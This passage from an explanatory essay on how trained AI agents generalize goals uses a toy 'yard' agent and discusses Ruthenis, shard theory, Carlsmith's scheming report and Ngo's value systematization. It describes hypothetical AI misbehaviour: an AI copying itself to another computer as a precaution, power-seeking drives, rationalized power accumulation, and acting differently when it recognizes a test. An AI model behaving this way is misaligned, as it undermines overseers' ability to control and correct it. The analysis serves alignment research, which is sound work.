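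Ruthenis replied that each new training scenario rules out some of the goals the agent might have learned, so more varied training should leave a goal closer to the intended one. The commenter objected that an agent could use the extra information to improve its beliefs without changing its values. It could know exactly how its trainers calculate reward and still not care about getting it. The commenter also doubted that trainers could ever cover enough situations, partly because they would have to foresee the new ones the agent itself would create.

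The linear theory gives Ruthenis some support, but only if the training tasks vary the incidental cues. Suppose timber is useless in the ten exceptions because time is short, and the agent can detect both the shortage of time and the bell that announces it. A single-layer network that starts at zero splits the correction evenly between the two cues, so in a new task with little time and no bell, it applies only half the correction. If the trainers instead use nine different signals, such as a bell, a whistle and a shouted deadline, the shortage of time gets nine-tenths of the correction and each signal gets one-tenth. Adding more tasks with the same bell would leave the split even.

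### Do the results apply to pretrained agents?

A language model can already tell a request to build a bridge from a request to deliver a message, so it may not pass through a stage of treating them alike. The two-context example can represent this if pretraining has already fixed the network's first layer and only the second layer is still learning. If the first layer carries a mode with strength c, the strength of that mode in the whole network is then

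a(t) = s(1 − e^(−c²t/τ)),

starting from zero. The fraction of the mode that the network has learned now depends on c, which pretraining determined, and no longer on the singular value s. If c is the same for the shared mode and the contrast mode, the two grow in step and the prediction for "gather more" in B stays at 0 throughout. If c is twice as large for the shared mode, the prediction peaks at about 0.24, and if it is four times as large, at about 0.39.

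A model can therefore overapply a tendency even when it can tell the contexts apart, if the difference between them isn't prominent compared with what they have in common. The calculation is simplified, since training often changes every layer. The model may also rely on a prominent but wrong distinction, as GPT-4o apparently did when it misbehaved on prompts formatted like code.

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty, because an agent's own choices affect which corrections it receives. The commenter on Ruthenis's essay noted that an agent would receive little further correction if it pursued the intended goal, but also if it stopped exploring or systematically avoided rewards. Shrinking updates therefore don't prove that the agent has learned the intended goal.

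But pretraining could help with exploration. An agent that has read about deadlines may pass the timber 10% of the time on its first message-carrying task, while an agent trained from scratch might come to do so only 0.1% of the time. In the policy-gradient example from *Ray Interference*, a difference of that size made learning more than seventy times faster. So a pretrained agent could skip the broad stage and still learn exceptions that an agent trained from scratch would miss.

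### Habits that compete

In the five premises, the timber habit is a single tendency that narrows. In shard theory, it is one of several influences that can be active at once. When the yard agent hears the bell near a pile of timber, one habit favors picking up the timber and another favors hurrying on. Training narrows the agent's behavior by making the hurrying habit stronger when the bell rings, and may leave the timber habit intact.

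In an unfamiliar task, this agent would do whatever its strongest habit favored. It might leave the timber alone if it heard a bell, collect the timber if it saw a half-built wall, and waver if both were present. Turner expects a habit that training has reinforced in many tasks to become active in many contexts, including ones where it serves no purpose. A weak form of this would be the yard agent carrying away a few extra planks. Turner's example of the strong form is an AI that copies itself to another computer in case something happens to the original.

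Gwern doubts that such a habit differs from ordinary instrumental behavior. Every agent must at some point stop weighing reasons and act, as a muscle contracts when the brain signals it to. An intrinsic drive for power might then just be how a sensible agent prepares for trouble. But the difference matters when preparation can't help. If an agent knows the yard is about to close for good, the sensible policy is to leave the timber alone, but an agent with the drive would keep loading it.

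### When heuristics beat planning

In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith argues that acting well across varied environments generally favors explicit reasoning about means and ends, while acting quickly within a limited range of environments plausibly favors such heuristics. A trader who has absorbed the right rules of thumb for the bond market will often do better than one who reasons about every trade, but the same rules would work badly for trading cryptocurrency. Carlsmith expects even somewhat superhuman AI systems to remain partly dependent on heuristics, because their resources and experience will also be limited.

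In the yard, a planner that handled all ten exceptions correctly would gain only 0.3 points per task, so planning would be worthwhile only if the time and computation it took were worth less than that. With thirty exceptions, the gain would be 0.9 points. A heuristic that included the exceptions would do as well as the planner without the extra time and computation, provided training had covered them all. If Carlsmith's argument is right, we should therefore expect heuristics in a yard that stays the same and more planning in one that keeps changing.

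Carlsmith also doubts that an agent's goals are always separate from its abilities. He imagines two equally capable people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred simply enjoys the work. Bob would probably do the job less well, because his compassion would distract him and make him gentler with the animals. An agent might likewise plan to deliver its message on time and still slow down at every pile of timber. This habit could show up in its delivery times but not in a count of the timber it collected. Carlsmith offers these as plausible considerations, not experimental findings.

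### One goal for every environment

Ruthenis takes the argument about variety further. He uses "wrapper-mind" to mean an agent that subordinates everything else to one explicit goal. He accepts that heuristics are often faster and sometimes just as good, and that shard theory describes a real stage of development. But he argues that if training is varied enough and includes situations new to the agent, any fixed set of heuristics will eventually fail to match the reward. Training would then favor a wrapper-mind whose goal is reward or something closely correlated with it.

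He also argues that training would instill in such an agent a drive to take every chance to acquire useful resources. The agent would sometimes find itself in an environment where resources were scarce, without warning, so each missed chance would eventually hurt its score.

In the yard, a planner of this kind would leave the timber when the bell rang, because collecting it would lower the score. It would also leave timber in an unfamiliar task if it could tell that timber was useless there. But if the agent could keep what it collected, and a load of timber would be worth more than 3 points in later tasks, the planner would stop for it and deliver the message late. Whether a task is an exception would then depend on what came after it, and the planner would gather much more in pursuit of the same goal, even without a timber heuristic.

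The commenter thought much of this argument was circular. If an agent fails to pursue the reward, a defender can always reply that its training was not varied enough. An agent with a different goal could also score as well as one that pursued the reward, if it understood that scoring well was useful, and the two would be indistinguishable in training. Ruthenis agreed that training would probably produce an imperfect version of the intended goal, and that the result might be a messy combination of habits instead of a single fixed goal. They still disagreed mainly about whether training would keep correcting a planner once the planner could influence its own training.

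### Broad values that absorb narrow ones

What Ngo calls value systematization is the opposite of the narrowing that the five premises predict. An agent starts with fairly specific values and learns to represent them as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Similarly, Newton's mechanics became a special case of relativity, and utilitarians reduce many moral intuitions to a concern for welfare. An AI that valued curiosity, access to more tools and stockpiling resources might come to value "gaining power over the world".

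Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and *conservatism*, which means keeping existing values and goals. Neural networks tend to favor simple solutions, and trainers often strengthen this preference. But gradient descent also favors conservatism, because it usually changes a network's values slowly, and the early layers may be especially hard to change. Ngo wants better ways to measure both simplicity and conservatism, since a small change to the weights could turn an end into a means.

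A yard agent could therefore learn to collect timber for bridges, rope for scaffolds and nails for sheds, and later come to value being well supplied. It would still leave the timber alone in the ten exceptions, as long as training continued to penalize it for collecting there. But in new tasks it might gather any materials it could, including ones it had never collected in training. According to Ngo, a new situation could trigger the change after training ends, just as a politician may think seriously about what to do with power only after winning an election. In that case, comparing copies of the agent saved during training would not reveal the change.

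Ngo also describes the reverse process, value concretization. Suppose an AI that values acquiring resources trains further in environments where money is the only resource. Valuing money would earn just as much reward, and if it were simpler for the network to represent, the broader value could disappear. The tendency would narrow even though training never penalized the broader version. This argument depends on the network simplifying its values even when they cause no errors.

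In the comments, Ruthenis objected to value systematization. He wrote that the clearest human cases come from people who deliberately do moral philosophy, and are not evidence about what gradient descent does. He also argued that an agent that cares about three things has no obvious reason to replace them with a fourth that explains them. It could use the broader value as a shortcut and still check its plans against the original three. Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to settle conflicts, so a capable agent would have a reason to revise them. He added that new concepts change how people understand old ones, as Darwin's theory changed the idea of fitness.

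Another commenter pointed out that an agent can also resolve a conflict by adding a special case, such as "in this situation, this rule wins". As chess experts improve, their rules become more fine-grained and gain more exceptions. If yard agents learn as those experts do, they will add exceptions to the timber habit rather than absorb it into a broader value. Ngo acknowledges that his account is very speculative.

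### Planning in the service of a habit, or in its place

In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis describes in more detail how an agent full of heuristics might acquire a planner. He assumes the heuristics already earn at least half the available reward, but the environment is too complex for them to do much better. Training could not connect a new planner to the reward and cut out the heuristics. The heuristics contain knowledge the planner doesn't have, so the score would fall, and training makes only changes that raise the score immediately.

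The heuristics would therefore control the planner at first. They could determine which problems it works on, steer its search away from certain plans, or override the actions it recommends. In the yard, the timber habit might lead the planner to work on reaching a pile behind a locked gate, and the planner would find a way around. Planning would make the habit more capable without making it any narrower. Turner worries about a related case, in which an AI keeps taking more power and explains each step as benefiting the user. Such an AI might sincerely believe its explanations, in which case asking about its motives would not expose the habit.

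Later, the planner might work out what each heuristic tends to achieve, perhaps by simulating different situations and observing which heuristics respond. If several heuristics contribute to the same larger result, it could adopt that result as a goal and drop the original targets. Ruthenis gives the example of a man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows and concluded that he really valued status. He would then happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne.

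Ruthenis suggests that a merged goal would be about as strong as the goals it replaced combined. Merging could therefore undo narrowing that depends on one habit outweighing another. Suppose an agent's habits of collecting timber, rope and nails each have a strength of 0.4, and its habit of delivering messages on time has a strength of 1. If the agent meets only one material at a time, delivery always outweighs collecting. If it merges the three collecting habits into a general goal of being well supplied, that goal has a strength of about 1.2 and can outweigh delivery wherever any supplies are available. Further training could correct this, but only in the contexts it covered.

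The order of learning would matter too. Someone who enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them might conclude "I like spiders" and only later, in a country full of spiders, discover that they are afraid to be near one. According to Ruthenis, this person might settle on liking spiders from a distance, whereas someone who had felt the fear from the beginning might never have grown so fond of them. Similarly, a yard agent that formed a general goal of being well supplied before it met any deadlines might treat deadlines as minor restrictions on that goal. In the linear theory, the order of learning has no such role.

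Researchers could look for these differences with a task in which no materials are useful. The site would have timber behind a locked gate and a pile of plastic beams in the open. The agent would know that the beams are as good as timber for building, but would never have collected them in training. An agent following a simple timber heuristic would go to the gate and keep reaching through it. An agent that planned in service of that heuristic would find another way to the timber. An agent with a general goal of being well supplied would take the beams, and one that planned only for its current task would take nothing. An agent might also take nothing because it recognized the test, so researchers would need to repeat the test in situations where the agent had no reason to think anyone was watching.
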